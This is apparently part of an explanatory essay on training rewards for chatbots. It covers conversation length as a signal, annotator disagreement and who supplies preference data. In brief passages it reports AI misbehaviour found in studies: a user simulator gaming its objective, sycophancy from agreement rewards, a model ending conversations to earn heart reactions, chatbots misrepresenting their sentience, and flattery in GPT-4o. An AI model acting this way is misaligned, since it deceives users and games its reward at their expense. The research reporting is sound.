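The first part measures whether the user got the right result, for example whether the code passes its tests. The middle part lowers the reward as length increases, the reverse of Chai's rule. The last part is an AI judge's score for qualities such as interactivity. With two simulated turns after the tenant's first message, the clarifying question leads to a complete letter and an answer to her last question, while the general letter would still lack two of the four details.

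In a similar case from their coding experiments, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed the user also wanted to remove common words, and its final code was wrong. Wu and colleagues' model first asked about the user's preferences, and its final code passed every test. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness rated the response with the wrong assumptions higher, while the reward based on simulated turns strongly favoured the questions.

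They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and compared it with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions. These are the results of their online DPO variant with simulated users:

| Task | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | Trained on simulated futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding (share passing tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
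| Maths (share correct) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The gains over prompting are modest, but the conversations also became shorter. In the maths task, the model wrote about 2,370 tokens per conversation, down from 3,400 for the original. In another test, it asked a question in response to 53% of ambiguous queries, compared with 16% for the original, but it also answered fewer unambiguous queries directly (72%, down from 90%).

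Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of the three models. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher and time spent was 10.4% lower than with the original model. This is better evidence than the simulations, but every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so the study couldn't show whether people would have finished in fewer. Some participants complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

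The value of a clarifying question in training depends on how the simulated user behaves. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulator trained to cover its task fully can game that objective by putting all the information in its first message. A policy trained with such a simulator would have no reason to learn to ask for information.

### Methods from 2026

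Several newer methods combine a reward for the whole conversation with rewards for individual turns. *MICA* (2026) does this for emotional support, and *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) does it for sales agents, using fixed rules to score each turn for repetition, length and style. *EIBench* (2026) tracks a simulated user's emotional state and rewards each response according to how that state then changes. ITPO, described in the credit assignment survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), works out turn-level rewards from the final outcome alone. Its developers have applied it to tutoring and recommendation.

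Slingshot AI has tried a related approach on real users of Ash, its mental-health support chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 signals of what a user would do later, including expressing an insight, complaining, writing longer messages and returning within a set number of days. They used a weighted sum of the predictions as the reward.

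Zhu and colleagues first tested different weights for the reward signals on simulated users, choosing the best of four responses each time. Rewarding only the user's predicted return raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points, because one response rarely makes much difference to whether someone comes back days later. A mix of 26 signals raised it by 1.54 points. Rewarding agreement alone raised it by 1.47 points but made users write less, which they treat as a sign of sycophancy. Rewarding longer user messages lowered predicted retention by 1.08 points and increased expressions of distress by 2.4 points.

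Slingshot then trained a model on the 26-signal mix and compared it with the existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned after seven days was 2.6 percentage points higher with the new model. Its users also expressed more insight and positive emotion, but the experiment didn't measure clinical symptoms.

Zhu and colleagues also found that a reward that works well for choosing between responses can work badly for training. When they trained a policy online against the same mix, its responses grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content, and simulated users disengaged more often. Chai's results came from selection alone, so they don't show what would happen if a company trained a model to prolong conversations.

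### What a long conversation means

A reward based on the number of turns counts long conversations as successes, whatever made them long. The tenant's conversation took six turns because the model kept missing what she needed. The novelist's may be long because she is enjoying it. Someone else may talk to a companion chatbot for hours because they have come to depend on it.

Some of the evidence that length reflects interest comes from outside chat. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that users of a content recommender came back sooner after longer sessions, whatever cutoff the researchers used to separate long from short. This may simply be because keen users do both, and heavy but shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of later retention.

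In coding, long conversations seem more often to reflect failure. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that satisfaction fell as conversations got longer, and that long ones typically followed first answers that missed the user's needs. Chai's retry label may have helped retention because it marked some bad responses that would have counted as good based on continuation alone.

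Some long conversations may be harmful. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to bring up such subjects. But rewarding continuation could reinforce these messages even if they don't cause the longer conversations.

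Companion chatbots don't necessarily create a habit in most people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned participants to a chatbot or to word games. After the study ended, 22% of the chatbot group kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group kept playing. This is good evidence against assuming that ordinary use leads to dependence, but people assigned a chatbot may differ greatly from the few who seek one out and send thousands of messages.

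None of these studies separates interest, failure and dependence in the same group of users. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to separating interest from failure. It found that satisfaction depended on combinations of signals, and fell most when a user kept prompting consistently while the model's answers became less relevant. *AttuneBench* (2026) reports that conversation length was roughly unrelated to model quality in emotional conversations, but only 38 of its 200 conversations had more than six turns, so it had little chance of detecting a relationship.

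The best argument for using length is that every conversation has one, so unlike clicks, it covers people who never give feedback. It also takes no extra effort to record. Length makes some sense for casual chat, which has no task to finish, and Chai's reward for continuation did raise retention. WildReward also counts some engaged follow-up questions as approval, though its scores depend on what the user wrote as well as whether they wrote.

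The argument against rewarding longer conversations is that a better answer often makes the next message unnecessary. Rewarding length also gives most of the positive labels to conversations with people who already talk a lot. Penalising length is also risky, since a model can shorten conversations by cutting off users who wanted to continue. In Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model heavily optimised to earn heart reactions began to end conversations unnecessarily.

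Conversation length is probably most useful for comparing responses to similar requests, alongside some sign of whether the user got what they wanted. Retention can't show whether a companion chatbot's users are interested or dependent, because both groups come back. A company could find out more by randomly assigning users to models that prolong conversations to different degrees, then asking them weeks later how they are and whether they wish they had spent less time talking.

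## What a comparison tells when a request has no single right answer

A program can compare a maths answer with a known one or run code against tests, but it can't check whether a companion chatbot gave the right reply. Developers therefore now use reward models mainly for open-ended requests, such as the tenant's letter to her landlord. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that production pipelines often combine these checks with reward models, and cites the 2025 reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

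Most everyday requests may be open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort English queries from WildChat by whether they allowed one acceptable answer or several. About 26,000 allowed several and 8,800 only one. The sample contains only single-turn conversations and queries of up to 200 characters, so it leaves out long debugging sessions and probably overstates the open-ended share.

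### What each reward improves

Yin and colleagues tested the two rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Alibaba model, on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the reward between runs. MATH500 measures the share of maths problems the model solves. The other two tests measure its win rate on open-ended requests, as judged by another language model.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
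|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Competition maths | Checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Competition maths | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many subjects | Checker | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

The reward model helped most on open-ended requests, and more so when the training prompts were open-ended too. That supports the current practice of using checkers for maths and reward models for open-ended requests, but on maths prompts the reward model nearly matched the checker without ever being given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that it may have learned something about correctness from its preference data. The checker kept an advantage on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against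 11.7%) and on one of the two coding tests. The open-ended gains are less certain, because the AI judge may share some of the reward model's preferences.

Rubrics fall between the two rewards. A rubric is a written list of criteria, and a language model checks which of them a response meets. For the tenant's letter, the criteria might be that it mentions her three phone calls, sets a deadline and stays polite. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) likewise extends rewards based on reference answers to open-ended generation. A checker can confirm that the letter contains a deadline, but somebody had to decide that a deadline matters. If two letters meet every criterion, the rubric doesn't favor either, and choosing between them is again a matter of preference.

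### How disagreement shrinks the signal

Suppose a share *p* of judges would choose response *a* over response *b*. With enough votes, the Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of

$$r(a) - r(b) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Usually the developer has only one vote and wants to know which response most judges prefer. If both responses were equally likely to be the favourite beforehand, one vote supplies

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

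bits of information, where one full bit would settle the question. The last column below gives the number of independent votes needed for the majority to pick the favourite 95% of the time.

| Judges who prefer *a* | Score gap | Information in one vote | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.53 bits | 3 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.19 bits | 9 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.03 bits | About 65 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.007 bits | About 270 |

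As the score gap between two responses shrinks, the information in a comparison shrinks much faster. This limits what a developer can learn from a long creative conversation, even if every turn has a label. If the novelist compares two versions of a scene at each of 40 turns, and readers in general would split 55 to 45 on each pair, her 40 choices together give about 0.29 bits of information about what those readers prefer. One comparison on which 90% of judges agree gives nearly twice as much.

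These figures assume that every judge's vote is a random draw with the same probability *p*. Suppose 55% of votes favour a polite letter to the landlord over a firm one. Every judge might be almost indifferent and choose the polite letter 55% of the time, or 55% of judges might always want a polite letter and 45% always a firm one. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 0.20 in both cases.

If the developer records who cast each vote, repeated choices by the same judge can distinguish the two cases. When judges have fixed tastes, a single vote gives 0.99 bits of information about which group the judge belongs to, but only 0.007 bits about the majority's preference. Knowing the group predicts that judge's later choices between polite and firm letters. A pooled reward model discards the information about groups, and a developer who keeps it still has to decide how to combine groups with opposed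 preferences.

### Why annotators disagree

Collecting more votes would cancel out disagreement between annotators if most of it came from carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, as were 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

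The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs to find out why people had disagreed. One pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |
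| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Most of these disagreements would remain even if every annotator read both responses carefully. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and either could suit a particular person. The percentages come from small samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes (kappa just under 0.6), so the ranking of the causes is more reliable than the exact figures.

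Errors are a partial exception, because a response can be objectively wrong. An annotator who misses a mistake in a proof adds noise that a more careful annotator would not. A developer who sees only two conflicting votes can't tell whether one annotator missed an error or the two have different tastes.

### Whether reward models notice disagreement

Zhang and colleagues found that standard Bradley–Terry reward models produced similar score gaps whether annotators agreed or disagreed about a pair of responses. A reward model could instead represent disagreement by giving both responses similar scores.

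Developers often replace several votes with the majority's choice, which discards any disagreement before the reward model is trained. But training on every individual vote in MultiPref made the model less confident in general without teaching it which pairs people disagree about. The average probability it gave to the response it scored higher fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs with clear agreement, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

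The researchers used the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses to identify contested pairs, treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They calculated how often this method ranked a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one. The standard reward models, including two large public ones, were right 40–49% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

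AI judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they clearly agreed (73.1%). Developers who replace annotators with AI judges would therefore get a clear preference for many requests on which people differ.

HelpSteer2 has three to five judgments per pair and MultiPref has four, too few to estimate how people in general would split. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended queries. They compared the average human preference on each pair with the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two responses, and did this for six reward models. Across all pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.40. On the 60% of pairs that people most often considered similar in quality, they ranged from about 0 to 0.21. Correlations also fell on the 65% of pairs with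 the most disagreement, where the best reward model's dropped from 0.40 to 0.17.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated where several answers are equally good. This is probably true, but the drop in correlation is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Human preferences vary less among pairs of similar quality, so the correlation would fall for any imperfect scorer, even one whose errors were no larger than usual. The low correlations across all pairs are stronger evidence, as is Zhang and colleagues' finding that the score gaps don't shrink.

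### When the candidates are too similar

A comparison can also be uninformative because both responses contain the same idea. Jiang and colleagues argue that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters of answers, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. In their sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river, but the rest were spread across many other images rather than forming a second cluster. They also object that Jiang and colleagues used a similarity score of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, when 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas exceed it simply because they answer the same prompt. Their critique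 still leaves a smaller effect, and it doesn't cover the tests of reward models.

Both papers suggest that the two responses compared in preference data may often express the same idea. If a developer drew two responses at random from a pool in which 80.5% use the river, both would use it about 65% of the time. In those cases, the annotator could choose between two wordings but could not express a preference for a different image. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. A developer could use such a prompt to generate the two candidates, which would make comparisons more informative without extra annotators.

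### Leaving out contested comparisons

Developers often treat disagreement as noise and remove it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, leaving out zero to discourage neutral answers. It kept the three judgments that agreed most closely and removed the 10% of tasks in which even these were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three judgments and excluded the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero.

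A sample could score zero even when two of the three annotators preferred the same response. If two slightly preferred the first letter and one slightly preferred the second, the average was a third of a point, which rounds to zero. Such a split is a weak signal of the majority's preference, but it is good evidence that people differ. Annotator agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after these steps. Much of the increase comes from removing disagreements from the data, so it doesn't mean that people agree about ordinary requests.

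Three votes also identify contested pairs poorly. If people in general split 55 to 45, three random judges will be unanimous about 26% of the time. If 90% of people prefer one response, the three judges will disagree about 27% of the time. Filtering out pairs on which the judges disagree therefore keeps some pairs that divide people almost evenly and discards some with a clear preference.

Other methods drop different cases. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on MultiPref and discarded ties, though they note that ties could be used as evidence of small differences. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, scored five public preference datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, it agreed with only 70–80% of the recorded choices. Agreement was higher for the fifth, a coding dataset, perhaps because syntax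 errors and missing features are easier to spot. The researchers then built a smaller dataset, UltraMix, from pairs that had good prompts and in which the reward model also favoured the chosen response.

Filtering seems to improve benchmark scores. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best original dataset but did better on key tests. There is also direct evidence that ambiguous comparisons teach a reward model little. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, then ranked every pair of responses by the gap between their scores, averaged across the models. New reward models trained only on pairs with an average gap near zero did about as well as guessing. In one such pair, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both responses ask what kind they want.

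These results don't show that filtering is harmless for open-ended requests. Djuhera and colleagues tested their models mainly on knowledge, reasoning, maths, instruction following and code, where most questions have a correct answer. Brainstorming, role play, editing and planning each made up only 2–6% of the general datasets they studied, so a filter that removes contested pairs could leave very few examples of them. The requests also stay in the policy's training after the comparisons are removed. The reward model will still score the tenant's letters, but only by extrapolating from cases in which people agreed.

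### What decides when substance doesn't

When two responses are equally good in substance, small preferences for style can decide the comparison. Suppose a longer response gets a bonus of 0.3 points. If the longer response is also 2.2 points better in substance, the bonus raises its chance of winning from 90% to 92%. If the two are equal in substance, the bonus raises that chance from 50% to 57%.

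Training can enlarge this effect, as it can any mild preference. If the policy initially writes the long and short versions equally often, the exact solution with β = 0.1 produces the long version 95% of the time.

When Yin and colleagues trained models with a reward model, the models gave longer responses to open-ended requests as the training prompts became more open-ended. But length was not the main reason the chat-trained model did better than the model trained on maths with a checker. When Arena-Hard's scoring discounted length and formatting, the chat-trained model won 77.0% of the time and the maths-trained model won 62.8%, so the gap shrank only from 15.2 to 14.2 percentage points.

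Some reward models rely too much on formatting and other surface features, as the conventional models' scores on RM-Bench Hard suggested. But people don't all share the same bias. Past annotators have favoured longer responses on average, yet amount of detail was the most common cause of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*. Correcting the average bias in a pooled reward model would still leave everyone with responses of roughly the same length.

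Even the order of the responses may affect which one annotators prefer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Slight preferences accounted for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap, which is consistent with order mattering most when annotators have little other reason to choose. But the second response may also have come from a stronger model more often, which could also explain the gap. Randomizing the order would rule out that explanation and keep any order effect from consistently favoring one model.

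Evidence about familiarity is less direct. Jiang and colleagues also scored responses by how predictable they were to language models. Over the 500 pairs, the correlation between these scores and human preferences was 0.31 to 0.46, higher than for most of the reward models' scores. Presumably more predictable text scored higher, which would fit a preference for familiar writing. But clear, competent writing is also predictable, and the study didn't vary familiarity while keeping quality the same.

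Zhang and colleagues tested AI judges on contested pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused. The judges preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. This shows a bias towards compliance, which is different from the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025. The judges also gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations of an unclear request and 6.9 to those that asked what the user meant, so the question that would have saved the tenant several turns would probably have lost the comparison.

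### Remedies that use disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of opinions. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to give each response an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how much people's scores vary. For a pair of responses, it calculates

$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

where λ sets the weight of the variation. A low value means that opinions vary widely compared with the gap between the averages, so people will probably disagree. This ranked contested pairs correctly 62% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 46% for a standard model trained on majority votes. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at about 66%. Another version, which predicts how many people will give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These are modest results, but a developer could use them to find prompts that need more annotators.

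A cheaper method, label smoothing, stops the reward model from becoming too sure of a single vote. The loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log P - \alpha\log(1-P)$$

where *P* is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. The ordinary loss always falls as the score gap grows, but this one is lowest when *P* equals 1 − α. With α at 0.1, the reward model aims for a gap of 2.20, as if 90% of judges agreed. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the damage from noisy labels and helped the reward model learn more than surface patterns. But it applies the same doubt to every comparison. A pair on which people split 55 to 45 would need an α of 0.45.

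The same researchers also tried reversing labels when their ten reward models together scored the rejected response higher. This improved accuracy on held-out comparisons, so many of the reversed labels were probably mistakes. But on an open-ended request, a minority preference can look exactly like a mistake. If most people want a polite letter and the tenant wants a firm one, this method could record her as preferring the polite one. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to clean the test data, which may have made labels that matched GPT-4's choices look more correct.

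Other methods give clear preferences more influence. NVIDIA kept comparisons in which annotators slightly preferred one response, but multiplied the loss by 2 or 3 when the preference was stronger. This raised accuracy on RewardBench from 91.5% to 92.7%.

Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among MultiPref's four annotators per comparison to measure how strong a preference was. Their method ranks comparisons by agreement and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to those higher in the ranking. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Using annotators' own statements about the strength of their preferences raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance, and using response times didn't help.

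When it used agreement as the signal, the method matched the standard reward model's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs. But it needs several votes on each pair. A developer who switches from one vote per pair to four would need 2.8 times as many votes in total, even with 30% fewer pairs. The extra votes would also make the majority label more reliable, which would help the standard method too. With a fixed budget, the developer has to choose between learning how much people disagree about a few requests and covering more kinds of request with one vote each.

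## The users and annotators who supply most of the data

A small group of people often supplies a disproportionate share of preference data, but estimates of that group's size depend on what the developer counts. Collecting four votes on each pair of responses helps much less if the same few people cast most of them.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot. Fifty of them give 100 labels each, and the other 950 give two each. The fifty supply 5,000 of the 6,900 labels, so 5% of users supply 72% of the data. The mean is 6.9 labels per user, although the median is two.

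The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, summarises the whole distribution in one number. It is 0 if everyone gives the same number of labels and close to 1 if one person gives nearly all of them. When there are two groups of users and everyone within a group gives the same number of labels, it equals the heavy users' share of labels minus their share of users, which here is 0.67.

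A third measure is the effective number of users:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

where *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of labels from user *i*. If everyone gives equally, this is just the number of users. In the example it is about 94, so the data is as concentrated as if 94 people had supplied equal amounts. It is also the effective sample size when all of a person's labels agree with each other. If the correlation between one person's labels were only 0.05, the 6,900 labels would be worth about 1,500 independent ones.

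The first two measures depend on whether the developer counts people who never give a label. If the chatbot had another 99,000 users who never clicked anything, the same fifty people would be 0.05% of users but would still supply 72% of the labels, and the effective number would still be 94. Most users of real products leave no feedback, so a claim about "the top 1%" means little unless readers know whether it refers to 1% of all users or 1% of those who gave labels.

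### Paid annotators

Projects that hire annotators can control how much each person contributes. In *Community Alignment*, a dataset Meta released, 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 choices, each among four responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Anthropic's helpful and red-team data and with PRISM, an earlier dataset built to include diverse annotators. The averages below are calculated from the paper's totals.

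| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Average per annotator | Median per annotator | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | Unknown | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 19 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 67 | 66% |

The median annotator for Community Alignment completed 26 conversations of two to four turns, and the average was slightly lower. A few very prolific annotators would normally pull the average well above the median, so a distribution like the one in the example is unlikely, though a long tail is still possible.

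Anthropic's released data doesn't record who made each choice, so outsiders can't calculate a median. If 20 of the 115 annotators supplied 80% of the data, roughly as Anthropic's most active crowdworkers did, and contributions were equal within that group and among the other 95, the effective number of annotators would be about 31.

Annotators may each do a similar amount of work and still be unrepresentative as a group. Zhang, Milli and colleagues built subsets of Community Alignment balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but these include only 2,215 of the annotators, so a developer who trains on the full dataset loses that balance.

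Even representative annotators can't choose a response they aren't shown. In a separate survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed about 15,000 people in the same five countries responses that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, on average across 21 models. Asking a model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%.

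They then trained models on both kinds of candidate responses, with an AI judge always choosing the response closest to a given value. Models trained on the more varied candidates beat the originals on that value about 70–90% of the time, compared with only about half the time for models trained on the usual candidates. The exact win rates are uncertain because the same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results. But the gap suggests that hiring more religious annotators won't help much if every candidate response is secular.

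### WildChat's visitors

WildChat had no quotas for its users. *WildChat* (2024) describes the first release, which contained a million conversations and over 2.5 million turns. It covers 68 languages, according to *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), which warns that the dataset favours people who are comfortable with API-based interfaces. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 37,845 conversations from Australia in it, around 1% of the dataset, while Australia has about 0.3% of the world's population.

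WildChat has no user accounts, so researchers link conversations by a scrambled version of each visitor's IP address. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, removed addresses that had more than 161 conversations or appeared in more than three countries, states or languages. These 3,099 addresses, about 0.2% of the total, accounted for 677,000 conversations, or 21%. Many probably belonged to shared networks, such as those of universities, so this doesn't show that 0.2% of people supplied a fifth of the data. IP addresses can also hide heavy users, because someone who switches between home and mobile connections is counted as two people.

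The remaining 1.83 million addresses supplied 2.52 million conversations, an average of 1.4 each, so at least 62% of them had exactly one conversation. A developer could learn something about what these visitors ask for, but very little about any one visitor's tastes. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from up to 210,000 addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), or about five per address.

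Some of WildChat's "users" were probably scripts. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in the later data from prompts that repeated the same template, for tasks such as translation. They excluded everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these prompts. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring chat logs, also reveals large clusters on narrow subjects, including prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The subject alone doesn't show whether a cluster came from one busy person or from thousands of people with the same interest.

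### How heavy users differ

To see how typical WildChat is, Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They followed 11,905 Copilot users over six months in 2024, identifying them by logins and cookies, which are more reliable than IP addresses. Most were active on only a few days, while a small number were active on many.

People who were active on more days also had more conversations per day and sent more messages per conversation. Because these differences multiply, someone who is active on ten times as many days, with 1.5 times as many conversations per day and 1.5 times as many messages in each, sends 22.5 times as many messages. Counting only active days therefore understates how concentrated messages are among the most active people.

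Heavy users also wanted different things. The table shows the share of conversations on five subjects for low-activity users (1–10 active days) and high-activity users (26 or more):

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity | WildChat, high activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
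| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Overall, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even people who used WildChat only a few times asked about programming more often than heavy Copilot users, and they asked for creative writing more than three times as often. WildReward and several other methods that learn from users' next messages rely on WildChat, so their results may not apply to the average chatbot user.

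Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who became heavy users of Copilot behaved differently from the start, and that individuals changed little over the six months of the study. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the changes within one person's use. Copilot's overall mix of requests changed during the study, but mainly because newer users had different habits. These results count against the assumption that heavy users are simply more experienced, and that a model trained on their feedback will therefore suit other people once they have learned to use it.

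The heavy users also seemed to complete more tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two people who checked a sample of conversations agreed only 62% of the time on whether the task was completed, and the AI classifier tended to label clearly stated tasks as completed.

### ChatGPT's wider user base

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI and two universities, provides the best public evidence about a mass-market chatbot. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. The study used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages. It included only personal accounts and excluded users who said they were under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of training. The sample is therefore closer to the conversations OpenAI can train on than to everything people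 send.

Among users who gave their age, those aged 18–25 sent about 46% of messages. About 23% of the messages from users under 26 were for work. The share was higher in older groups, except among those aged 66 or over, where it was 16%.

Personal use also grew faster than work use:

| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

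About 29% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, including tutoring and how-to advice. By July 2025, writing and seeking information each made up about 24%. Programming made up only 4.2%, although Chatterji and colleagues note that much of it has moved to the API and dedicated coding tools. WildChat greatly overrepresents programming compared with ChatGPT. If a developer trained one reward model for all its products on labels from coding tools, programmers could easily have far more influence than their share of ChatGPT messages suggests.

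The user base also broadened. In the first few months after ChatGPT's release, about 80% of active users whose names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the figure was 48%. Between May 2024 and May 2025, adoption grew especially fast in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. These figures don't show how many messages or labels came from each group. People who signed up earlier consistently sent more messages than newer users, so early adopters probably still have a larger share of messages than of users.

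Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the work share to changes among existing users, whereas Hicke and Tomlinson attribute Copilot's changes mainly to new ones. The studies cover different products and periods, which may fully explain the disagreement. But the work share among existing users can also fall without any of them changing what they use ChatGPT for, if those who use it mostly for work become less active and those who use it for hobbies become more active.

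### From messages to labels

A group's share of labels depends on how many people are in it, how many messages each person sends and how often they label a response. For a group *g*,

$$\text{share of labels}_g = \frac{u_g\, m_g\, f_g}{\sum_h u_h\, m_h\, f_h}$$

where *u* is the group's share of users, *m* is messages per user and *f* is labels per message. The first two determine the share of messages. Nobody has published how *f* varies by age, but it could make a large difference:

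| How often users aged 18–25 label a response | Their share of messages | Their share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half as often as older users | 46% | 30% |
| Equally often | 46% | 46% |
| Twice as often | 46% | 63% |

The developer then changes the shares again by filtering and weighting the data. No company has published figures that connect users, messages and labels for a commercial model, so outsiders cannot tell whose preferences counted most.

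Chatterji and colleagues sampled one in every 10,000 conversations over a year and selected the responses that had both a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a further message from the user. Of about 60,000 such responses, 86% had a thumbs-up. This is even more positive than the Claude ratings, but it leaves out people who clicked and then left.

They also used GPT-5 to look for signs of satisfaction in users' next messages. The ratio of good to bad interactions was more than 7 for self-expression, such as chatting and role play, but only 2.7 for technical help. If these ratios are right, a few people who chat a lot could supply many positive labels while programmers supply more of the complaints. But the classifier's labels barely matched human judgments (a kappa of 0.14), and people hardly agreed with each other (0.20). Friendly language unrelated to response quality could also explain part of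 the gap.

### Emotional conversations

Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role play. These shares could come from everyone sending such messages occasionally, or from a few people sending little else.

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used AI classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as expressions of loneliness or affection, in more than three million ChatGPT conversations (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*). They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues, while most used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way.

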